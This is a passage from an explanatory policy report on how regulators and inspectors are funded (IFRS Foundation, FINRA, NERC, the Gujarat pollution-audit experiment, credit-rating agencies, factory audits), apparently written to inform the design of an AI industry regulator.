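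The foundation avoided the loss and finished 2025 with a pre-tax surplus of £1.7 million after aggressive cost cutting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026). It cut its staff from 369 to 321 and decided to shrink each board from 14 members to ten by the end of 2028. The trustees gave up their fees for the year. Some of the improvement was temporary, because the foundation had postponed technology projects and recruitment, and some contributions for 2024 had arrived late. Under the foundation's own allocation of costs, the IASB still ran a deficit of £1.4 million, while the ISSB had a surplus.

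A shortage of money can weaken a standard setter even if no donor objects to a particular rule, because a board with fewer staff may have to postpone difficult projects. The IASB shows little sign of this yet, having completed around 20 major projects since 2022. The foundation also had £49.2 million in reserves, enough for about nine months' spending. It calculated that it would run out of cash by June 2027 only if its income fell by about 57% and it took no action.

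The ISSB faced a more immediate problem because £8.1 million of its start-up funding was due to end in 2026. In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year operating and financing plan for both boards and a new ISSB office in Geneva. Governments, philanthropies and other contributors had committed money to the ISSB for 2027 to 2031, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*. Under the plan, the Foundation would also seek a wider range of funders for the IASB and encourage those who benefit from its standards to contribute, according to ESG Post's *IFRS Foundation unveils five-year strategy and new Geneva base for ISSB*.

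The newer board, the ISSB, thus has firmer promises of money than the IASB, although far more countries use the IASB's standards. Funders of the ISSB can get something specific in return, whereas a country that gives money to the IASB gets standards it could have used for free. The ISSB's start-up agreements with Canada, China, Germany and Japan include commitments on activities and staff in various locations, and philanthropies can support its work on climate change.

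Since 2007, foreign companies listed in the United States have been able to file accounts under the IASB's standards without reconciling them to American rules. In September 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC chair who later approved cuts to the PCAOB, warned that the SEC might reconsider this if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", Thomson Reuters reported. The SEC also wanted the foundation to put less emphasis on sustainability standards, according to Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards*.

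The foundation replied that the two boards operate and receive funding independently. According to an IFRS Foundation presentation, a jurisdiction can pay only for the board whose standards it uses. The SEC has a legitimate interest in whether the IASB can afford to do its job, but its demand also puts pressure on the foundation over the ISSB. No federal agency contributed in 2025; the American contributors were philanthropies, companies and the AICPA. The SEC's influence comes instead from its control over access to American investors.

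### Enron's question about a donation

When funding is voluntary, someone has to ask companies for money, including companies with a stake in the rules. In early 2001 the IASB's fundraisers asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Hitt and Schroeder's *Enron Hoped to Extend Influence To International Accounting Group*, in the Wall Street Journal, described an e-mail in which Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, said Enron wanted to know what it would get in return. After a Senate committee chairman revealed the exchange in February 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* reported that Enron had asked whether the donation would bring special access to the rule-making process.

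The e-mail is good evidence of what one potential donor hoped to buy, but it doesn't show that the IASB offered access, let alone that it changed a rule. Paul Volcker, the former head of the US Federal Reserve who chaired the trustees, denied that the board had ever received money from Enron. Enron's proposed gift of $100,000 a year would have been less than 2% of what corporate backers gave in 2001, which Accountancy Age's *IASB fails to name all donors* put at about $6 million.

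Anonymous donations made the IASB harder to defend. Five donors would not let it publish their names, and Volcker said, "There's nothing we can do about it." The IASB's fundraisers knew who these donors were, whereas the ASA does not know who pays its levy. Outsiders could not check whether the donors received special treatment. The foundation now publishes a list of contributors, with exact sums for some and broad ranges for many others.

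### Fair value in October 2008

Fair-value accounting requires a company to report some assets at their current market price. Suppose a bank holds bonds for trading that are worth £90 million on 1 July and £70 million on 30 September. It must report a £20 million loss for the quarter, even if it expects the borrowers to repay in full. As markets fell in 2008, such losses made banks that were already weak look worse.

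European banks complained that American rules let their competitors move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, while the IASB's rules did not. On 7 October 2008 the European Union's finance ministers called for equal treatment from the third quarter of that year, according to a European Commission statement republished by Mondo Visione (2008). The IASB changed its standard six days later, without its usual public consultation. The IFRS Foundation's *Reclassification of Financial Assets* (2008) cites the market collapse as the reason for immediate publication.

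The board also voted 11 to 2 to backdate the change to 1 July (IAS Plus, *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*), so the bank in the example could move its bonds at their July value of £90 million. It could then avoid reporting the £20 million fall, unless it had reason to doubt that the borrowers would repay. Many European banks used the new option in their 2008 accounts.

The Accountant reported that the IASB acted quickly because it feared the European Union would otherwise change the rules itself. The EU decides which of the board's standards become European law, and it had already left out parts of this one. Further omissions would have undermined the IASB's main aim, a single set of global rules. *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (Accountancy Age, 2008) reports that the IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, told a British parliamentary committee he had considered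 resigning but did not want to leave when the project was so close to success.

The board had a reasonable case for matching the American rule, and Tweedie said the episode reflected the problems that different standards create. The haste and the backdating are harder to defend. The pressure continued after the board gave way, and by the end of the month the European Commission had asked it to address three more matters in time for the 2008 accounts (IAS Plus, *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39*, 2008).

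European banks had much to gain from the change, just as American technology companies had gained from FASB's retreat on options. In both cases the effective threat came from politicians, who could take away a board's authority without cutting its income. A statutory fee would not have protected the IASB in 2008, because the EU could still have refused to adopt its standards. The European Commission has since become a large contributor to the IFRS Foundation, giving £2.6 million in 2025.

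## Regulators of brokers and power grids: compulsory fees under government supervision

Unlike the international accounting board, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, can make its members pay. It is a private non-profit company, but almost every American firm that trades shares for the public has to join. AI companies often cite it as a model for their own regulator.

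FINRA writes rules, inspects brokers and punishes those who break the rules. At the end of 2025 it had about 3,700 staff overseeing some 3,200 firms and 630,000 people working for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

### From club to compulsory membership

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed dealers in shares traded outside the stock exchanges to regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. They founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

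For decades brokers could stay out of the NASD, but doing so was expensive because the law let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

The SEC's control also grew slowly. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped it would never need to use the weapon. According to *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short. The SEC must now approve nearly all of FINRA's rules, and it can change or delete any of them. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

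### What brokers pay

FINRA bases its members' fees mainly on their revenue, trading and staff. The fee figures below come from its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), and the figures for fines from its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

| Source | Basis | 2025, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income assessment | A firm's revenue in the previous year | 524.6 |
| Trading activity fee | A firm's trades | 508.5 |
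| Personnel assessment | Number of registered staff | 123.0 |
| Registration fees | Registering firms and individuals | 101.6 |
| Fines | Misconduct | 74.2 |

FINRA also earns money from examinations, reviews of advertisements and work for stock exchanges.

The charges are small compared with the industry's revenue. FINRA's member firms took in $722.3 billion in 2024 and $776.8 billion in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. The fee on revenue therefore averaged about seven cents for every $100 of the previous year's revenue. At that rate, a firm with $1 billion in revenue would owe roughly $730,000, although the actual rate varies with firm size.

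These fees rise and fall with the market, like the British advertising levy and unlike the audit board's fee. In 2025 heavy trading brought in more than FINRA needed, and its board approved $150 million in rebates to members. A crash could reduce FINRA's income just as its work increased, because crashes tend to expose frauds.

FINRA's reserves for such a year stood at $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, enough to cover about 19 months of its planned 2026 spending. Most of this money originally came from the sale of Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD once owned. Outside managers invest the reserves, and a blind trust holds any individual bank or brokerage shares so that inspectors don't know which regulated firms FINRA has invested in.

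Fines could tempt a regulator to punish firms for the money. FINRA's budget therefore assumes that it will collect none, and its pay decisions take no account of them. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of fines separately, and may spend them on only four things:

- one-off investments that improve oversight or help firms comply
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's staff
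- projects that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary
- rebuilding reserves that have fallen too low

In 2025 FINRA identified $84.9 million of spending that met these conditions. Fines covered $74.2 million of it, and reserves and surplus income covered the rest. The policy weakens the temptation without removing it, because each dollar of fines is still a dollar FINRA doesn't have to find elsewhere. But fines made up only about 4% of its net revenue, so it could easily manage without them.

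### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 11 public members, ten from the industry and the chief executive. The public members therefore hold half the seats, one short of a majority. FINRA says they cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, although two used to be senior executives at Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler. The current chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James.

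Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Medium-sized firms elect one of the seven. In April 2026 FINRA had 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, and each group elects three, according to an election notice from FINRA (2026). A large firm's vote therefore counts about 18 times as much as a small firm's.

FINRA's board chooses its own public members from candidates that its nominating committee proposes. The SEC appoints none of them, whereas it appoints every member of the audit board. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, but FINRA's board approves it. FINRA must, however, file fee changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment.

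### The price of a Nasdaq share

The worst known case of capture at FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, came after membership had become compulsory. In the early 1990s the NASD owned Nasdaq and regulated the dealers who traded there. Each dealer quoted one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it, and earned the difference, called the spread, at investors' expense.

Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares they used only the even eighths, such as $20 and $20.25, so the smallest spread was 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the dealers' price and immediately sold them back lost at least $250, when the loss could have been $125.

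The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz drew public attention to the pattern in 1994. After an investigation, the SEC (1996) said that dealers had treated the practice as a professional norm and sometimes enforced it through intimidation. The NASD had known about it since at least 1990 but had not investigated. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC thought the practice harmed investors with or without one.

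In its full report, the SEC found that the dealers also had undue influence over the NASD's rules, its discipline and its admission of new members. Many dealers reported their trades late or refused to trade at the prices they had quoted, and the NASD was lax about both. It put more effort into policing traders whose use of Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders often cost the dealers money. An official study in 1963 had found similar abuses among dealers.

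No dealer could stop paying the NASD without leaving the business, so this capture did not depend on dealers threatening to withdraw. Dealers had influence through the NASD's governance, and the NASD had a commercial interest in Nasdaq's success.

The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It promised to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and surveillance instead of paying a penalty. It also gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put regulation in a separate subsidiary. The SEC told the NASD to protect its staff from members' commercial interests. The NASD sold Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006, which removed the most obvious conflict.

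### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed in December 2008 to a vast Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. FINRA and the NASD had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. From 1997, they also examined its trading every year.

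FINRA had a partial excuse because Madoff ran the fraud through an investment management business, which the SEC was legally responsible for inspecting. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated warnings. Since the SEC does not depend on brokers' membership fees, industry funding is a poor explanation for the failure.

FINRA had less excuse for failing to stop R. Allen Stanford's fraud, because brokers it supervised sold the bank certificates at the centre of it. InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009) put the fraud at $7.2 billion. FINRA had received warnings about the certificates years before the scheme collapsed.

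A committee of FINRA's board reviewed both cases, and FINRA (2009) published its report that September. The committee's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had led the Public Oversight Board when it dissolved itself in 2002. The committee wanted fraud detection to become a central part of examinations, according to *Finra's flaws exposed* in InvestmentNews. Investment Executive reported that the committee also urged FINRA to seek wider jurisdiction, buy better technology and end its "near-total reliance" on data from the firms it was examining.

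FINRA's chief executive, Richard Ketchum, accepted that the examinations had shortcomings and, in *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, promised to use the lessons to make FINRA stronger. The committee's advice about data matters for any inspector, because a regulator with a secure income can still miss a fraud if it checks only the records the fraudster gives it.

### Brokers who offend again

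FINRA keeps a public database of brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can measure repeat misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it to study American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found work in the industry within a year.

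The study counted settlements with customers as well as proven violations, so some of the advisers may have done little wrong. Even so, FINRA had the information to identify high-risk advisers, and it let most of them keep selling investments. In 2021 it adopted a rule that lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside for future claims. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry, about three in every 10,000.

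### Pay, discipline and accountability

FINRA's critics object to its executive pay. Robert Cook, the chief executive, had a salary of $1.1 million in 2026 and received $2.51 million in incentive pay. FINRA replies that it competes for staff with financial companies, which can also offer shares. A committee made up only of public board members reviews executive pay with the help of an outside consultant. Good pay may also keep staff from leaving for a regulated firm, as some left the audit board for KPMG. But brokers cannot refuse to fund these salaries, so they have reason to ask whether someone would do the chief executive's job as well for less.

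Another complaint is that FINRA treats large firms gently. In 2025 it expelled one firm and suspended four, but suspended 235 individuals. Its fines that year were about 0.01% of its members' revenue. FINRA says that it bases penalties on the facts of each case and published guidelines, and that it puts compensation for customers first. It ordered $17.1 million in compensation in 2025.

FINRA has sometimes punished a large member severely. In 2021 it ordered the online broker Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, the largest penalty in FINRA's history. Robinhood could not respond by leaving FINRA, as a newspaper could leave its press regulator after losing a ruling. Robinhood's chief legal officer now holds one of the industry seats on FINRA's board.

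FINRA's enforcement has declined in recent years. It brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), which linked the fall to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. Total fines rose, so FINRA may have been choosing bigger cases. It also cut about 500 jobs and planned to reduce operating expenses by a tenth in 2026, which it attributed to greater efficiency. FINRA was giving money back to members at the time, so a lack of funds did not force these cuts.

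Some firms want the enforcement process to change as well. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* says FINRA appears open to proposals that would let firms defend themselves earlier and earn credit for cooperation more easily.

Opponents of self-regulation call FINRA an unaccountable private body with the powers of a government agency. FINRA answers that Congress and the SEC oversee it, and that Congress's auditors check the SEC's oversight. This is a good answer about formal powers, but it also means that FINRA is accountable largely because it is not very independent of the government. Frazier argues that each new federal control brings more approvals, appeals and delays, which self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

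### The Alpine case

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has spent years arguing in court that FINRA is unconstitutional. FINRA accused the firm in 2019 of misusing customers' assets and charging unreasonable fees. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine to repay more than $2.3 million and barred it from membership. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster procedure to expel the firm, which it said had violated the panel's order more than 35,000 times (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*).

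Alpine argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much government power, and that if it is part of the government, its officers hold their posts unlawfully because they were not appointed as the Constitution requires. *Piecing Alpine Together*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, sets out both arguments.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a small part of the first argument, holding that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court reasoned that an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC cannot undo the damage. FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews fast-track expulsions before they take effect.

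Alpine Securities (2025) sought a broader ruling in its petition to the Supreme Court, challenging FINRA's structure and what it called "unfettered prosecutorial discretion" to enforce federal law. The court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but did not rule out future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

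The remaining questions went back to a trial court. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims. The eighth was that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, and she held that only an appeals court could hear it (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). She found that FINRA is a private body and stressed that the SEC can review virtually everything it does. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

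Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, told the magazine that the SEC's review was "symbolic at best" because it relied on the record FINRA had compiled. If a court accepted that view, much of the legal case for FINRA would weaken.

Other challenges continue. A North Carolina broker, Frank Black, appealed in March 2026 after losing a similar case (Pacific Legal Foundation's *Notice of Appeal* (2026)). In June another appeals court ruled against a brokerage owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the judges raised doubts about penalties imposed without a jury trial (InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026)).

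### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the rules that keep the grid running. Electricity companies founded it as a voluntary council in 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the north-east. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the voluntary standards. Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005. The next year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the government agency that oversees the American grid, chose NERC to enforce them.

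NERC divides its costs according to electricity use, so a utility whose customers use 2% of the electricity pays about 2% of the bill. Electricity use changes much less from year to year than stock trading, which makes each utility's share predictable. A utility cannot easily reduce its share except by selling less power.

FERC controls NERC's money more tightly than the SEC controls FINRA's. FERC must approve NERC's budget and business plan every year. NERC also uses the penalties it collects to reduce later charges, so it cannot spend them on extra projects as FINRA can. This gives NERC less reason to seek penalties and returns some of the money to the industry that paid it.

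FERC has less power over the rules than the SEC does. Industry representatives vote on draft standards, and FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to write one, but it cannot rewrite the text as the SEC can. The industry can therefore delay a demanding standard even though it cannot withhold the fees. Penalties, however, cannot take effect until FERC has had at least 30 days to review them. Alpine had to go to court to obtain that safeguard for expulsions.

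### What only the law can supply

A voluntary body such as IPSO can bind its members by contract, but a member can leave when the contract ends and stay in business. Federal law requires brokers to belong to FINRA, so a broker that leaves cannot keep working as one. A broker that refuses FINRA's inspectors therefore risks losing its livelihood, whereas audit firms faced no such risk when they kept the Public Oversight Board waiting for documents.

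The government's supervisory role also depends on legislation. A voluntary body could invite a public agency to comment on its rules and budget, but it could not give the agency power to rewrite the rules, or give a punished member the right to appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. American courts generally protect FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory decisions. A voluntary body that expelled a member would not have this protection, and its member companies could face an antitrust case for jointly excluding a competitor.

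Any regulator could adopt much of FINRA's internal design without a law. It could reserve half its board for outsiders, build up reserves to cover a year of spending, leave fines out of its budget and publish how it uses the fines. It could also charge fees based on revenue, but if membership were voluntary, the largest member would save the most by leaving.

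## What happens when the inspected party pays the inspector

Brokers fund FINRA, but they cannot choose their examiner or replace one who finds too much. Under a client-pays arrangement, the inspected party can do both, as companies can with their financial auditors. AI developers also contract with some of the outside evaluators that test their models. The evidence on client-pays is stronger than the evidence on dues or levies because economists have tested an alternative to it in a randomised experiment.

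### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

The system had several safeguards, including a rule that an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator's power to withdraw an auditor's certificate for filing false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all described the audits as unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper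 one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

The economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

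1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

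Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The legal limit for particles in smoke, one of the pollutants measured, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 73% of particle readings between 112.5 and 150, just within the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% just within the limit and 59% above it. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because plants cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

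| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings above the limit, all pollutants | 17% | 32% |
| Readings within the limit: auditors' share minus colleges' share | 29 points | 5 points |
| Smoke particles just within the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke particles just within the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |

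The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported far more smoke readings just within the limit than the colleges did, which shows that some were still cheating.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the economists could compare each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

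A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues thought the readings were genuine because those plants had bad records.

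The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

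### Which change made auditors honest?

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the plants also lost the right to choose their auditors, and the auditors faced checks and earned more. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test each change separately.

Some of the evidence points to causes other than who pays the auditor. When auditors under the new system began receiving bonuses for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The central pool had already been paying them for a year, so the change of payer cannot explain that rise. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, and something else may have happened at the same time, but the bonuses are the most likely explanation.

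The colleges also visited plants under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. After a college had checked one of an auditor's plants, that auditor reported more accurately at plants still under this system. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that an inspector whom the client pays can become more honest if someone else repeats the measurements.

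The size of the fee also mattered. An auditor who receives 24,000 rupees for work that costs 40,000 loses money by doing it properly, even if the government pays. But a higher fee alone would probably have failed, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant.

The changes probably strengthened one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, lenient auditors would get more work. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could still offer a bribe to an auditor it had not chosen. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for a central pool alone.

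The researchers financed the pool with money they had raised for the study. A permanent version would need another source, perhaps a statutory fee on the plants. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost plants, auditors and the regulator $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they relied on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They also warned that the benefits might shrink after two years if auditors learned to collude with the people checking them.

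### When Standard & Poor's changed its payer

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. A better rating lets the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond, borrow more cheaply. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970. Standard & Poor's (S&P), its main rival, switched from charging investors to charging issuers in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. If companies had just become safer, Moody's ratings should also have risen, and the gap would have remained.

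The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, the same as moving one bond in five up a whole category. This increase lowered the interest rate by around 0.1 percentage points, saving a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was larger, which Jiang and colleagues measured in the 2012 journal version by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This makes innocent explanations less plausible, such as S&P having been too harsh before 1974 or issuers sharing more information once they became clients. Neither would explain why the increase depended on the size of the fee.

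This study does more than the Gujarat experiment to isolate the effect of who pays, since S&P did not also start rechecking its ratings or accept randomly assigned clients in 1974. But issuers gained bargaining power when they began paying, and the study covers one switch by one agency half a century ago. Jiang and colleagues note that two later studies of mortgage-backed securities reached consistent results.

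Charging investors does not remove bias either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules often require institutions to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor that wants a risky bond's high yield without the extra capital also benefits from a generous rating.

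### The board that Congress postponed

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to structured products, securities that bundled many risky mortgages together. These products had far fewer issuers than ordinary bonds. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* argues that this gave each issuer considerable power over the agencies it paid, which worsened their conflict of interest, and that the products' complexity made inflated ratings harder to spot.

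In May 2010 Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed that issuers would still pay for ratings, but a board under the SEC would choose the agency that gave each new structured product its first rating. Issuers could not request a particular agency, and the board would have to consider a lottery or a rotation, according to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*. The agencies would still set their own fees, but the SEC would make sure these were reasonable, and the board would review each agency's accuracy every year, ThinkAdvisor (2010) reported.

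The Senate approved the plan 64 to 35, with 11 Republicans in favor (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*). Christopher Dodd, the Democrat who had written the wider financial reform bill, opposed it because he thought it needed more study. S&P objected that assigning agencies could reduce competition and make their opinions more alike. It also warned that investors might think the government had endorsed the ratings and rely on them too much (International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*).

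In June, House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a two-year study (Diaz 2010, *Conferees bearish on Franken's Wall Street reform plan*). Franken said the compromise still meant "definite action" at the end. But the final law required the SEC to create an assignment system only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". CEPR's *NYT and WaPo Can't Find Out About Franken Amendment* blames Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, for arranging the delay.

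The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to Orrick, a law firm, the study compared an assignment system with two alternatives: changing an existing SEC programme and finding new ways to pay the agencies. The study recommended a roundtable. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* included questions about what conflicts of interest the board would have, whether agencies should have to take part, and whether judging agencies by their accuracy would interfere with their methods. These questions were reasonable, but Congress had set no deadline for the SEC to resolve them, and the board was never created.

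S&P's best argument was its warning about official endorsement. Its point about competition is weaker, because agencies can win issuers' business by giving generous ratings. An assignment board could reward accuracy instead, as the Gujarat bonus did, but the accuracy of ratings takes longer to check. An engineering college can check a smoke reading within weeks, while a bond may take years to default.

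The market did not solve the problem either. Brookings' *A Real Fix for Credit Ratings* notes that agencies the SEC recognised after 2008 moved away from charging issuers and later moved back. Coffee argues in *Ratings Reform* that investors are unlikely to pay without some regulatory help, because once one investor buys a rating and the news spreads, the others can use it for free. He favoured letting investors choose the agency and having issuers pay.

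The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends charging issuers for ratings, arguing that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Its evidence is that mortgage securities with better ratings defaulted less often than those with worse ratings, even in the crisis. This shows that the agencies could rank securities, but not that the grades were right, because an agency that rated every security two categories too high would produce the same ranking.

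### Who pays for a factory audit

Clothing and toy brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits.

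Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit when the brand paid and 5.9 when the factory or its agent paid, about 8% fewer. The study compared each factory with itself at different times, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the result. It also adjusted for the auditors' training and experience and whether they had announced their visit.

Nobody assigned the payer at random. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and the auditing company's staff said the decision did not depend on a factory's record. But a brand that pays for an audit might care more about the result and press the auditors harder. The researchers were studying the auditors and included the payer only to adjust for its effect, so they examined it less closely than Duflo and colleagues examined payment in Gujarat.

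Other features of the audit team had effects of a similar size:

| Comparison | Difference in violations found |
|---|---|
| Factory or agent pays instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Team includes an auditor who has inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Four extra training courses for the best-trained auditor | About 0.6 more |

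A brand whose suppliers pay for their own audits could therefore recover much of the lost rigour by requiring well-trained, mixed teams that have not visited the factory before. The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate estimates, since the study did not test these measures together.

In Gujarat, auditors under the new system reported nearly twice as many readings over the limit, while in the factory audits, changing who paid made a difference of less than a tenth. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when the factories paid, so an auditor who pleased a factory by being lenient would not necessarily get more work from the brand. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different industries and kinds of violation, but it suggests that letting the inspected party choose its inspector does more damage than requiring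 it to pay.

Nobody systematically repeated the factory audits, so the study could not measure how many violations the auditors missed when the brand paid, but they may have missed many. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

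Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed many studies of auditors in finance, government programmes and supply chains. They found that auditors tended to be more lenient with long-standing clients and with clients to whom they could sell other services. More competition between auditors also made them more lenient. Competition improves the product in most markets, but a client paying for its own inspection may want a less rigorous one.

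### Underwriters Laboratories and the buyer at risk

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that tests products for safety, is often cited as an example of client-pays working well. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers wanted honest tests because they had to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, but people still trust the UL mark on billions of products.

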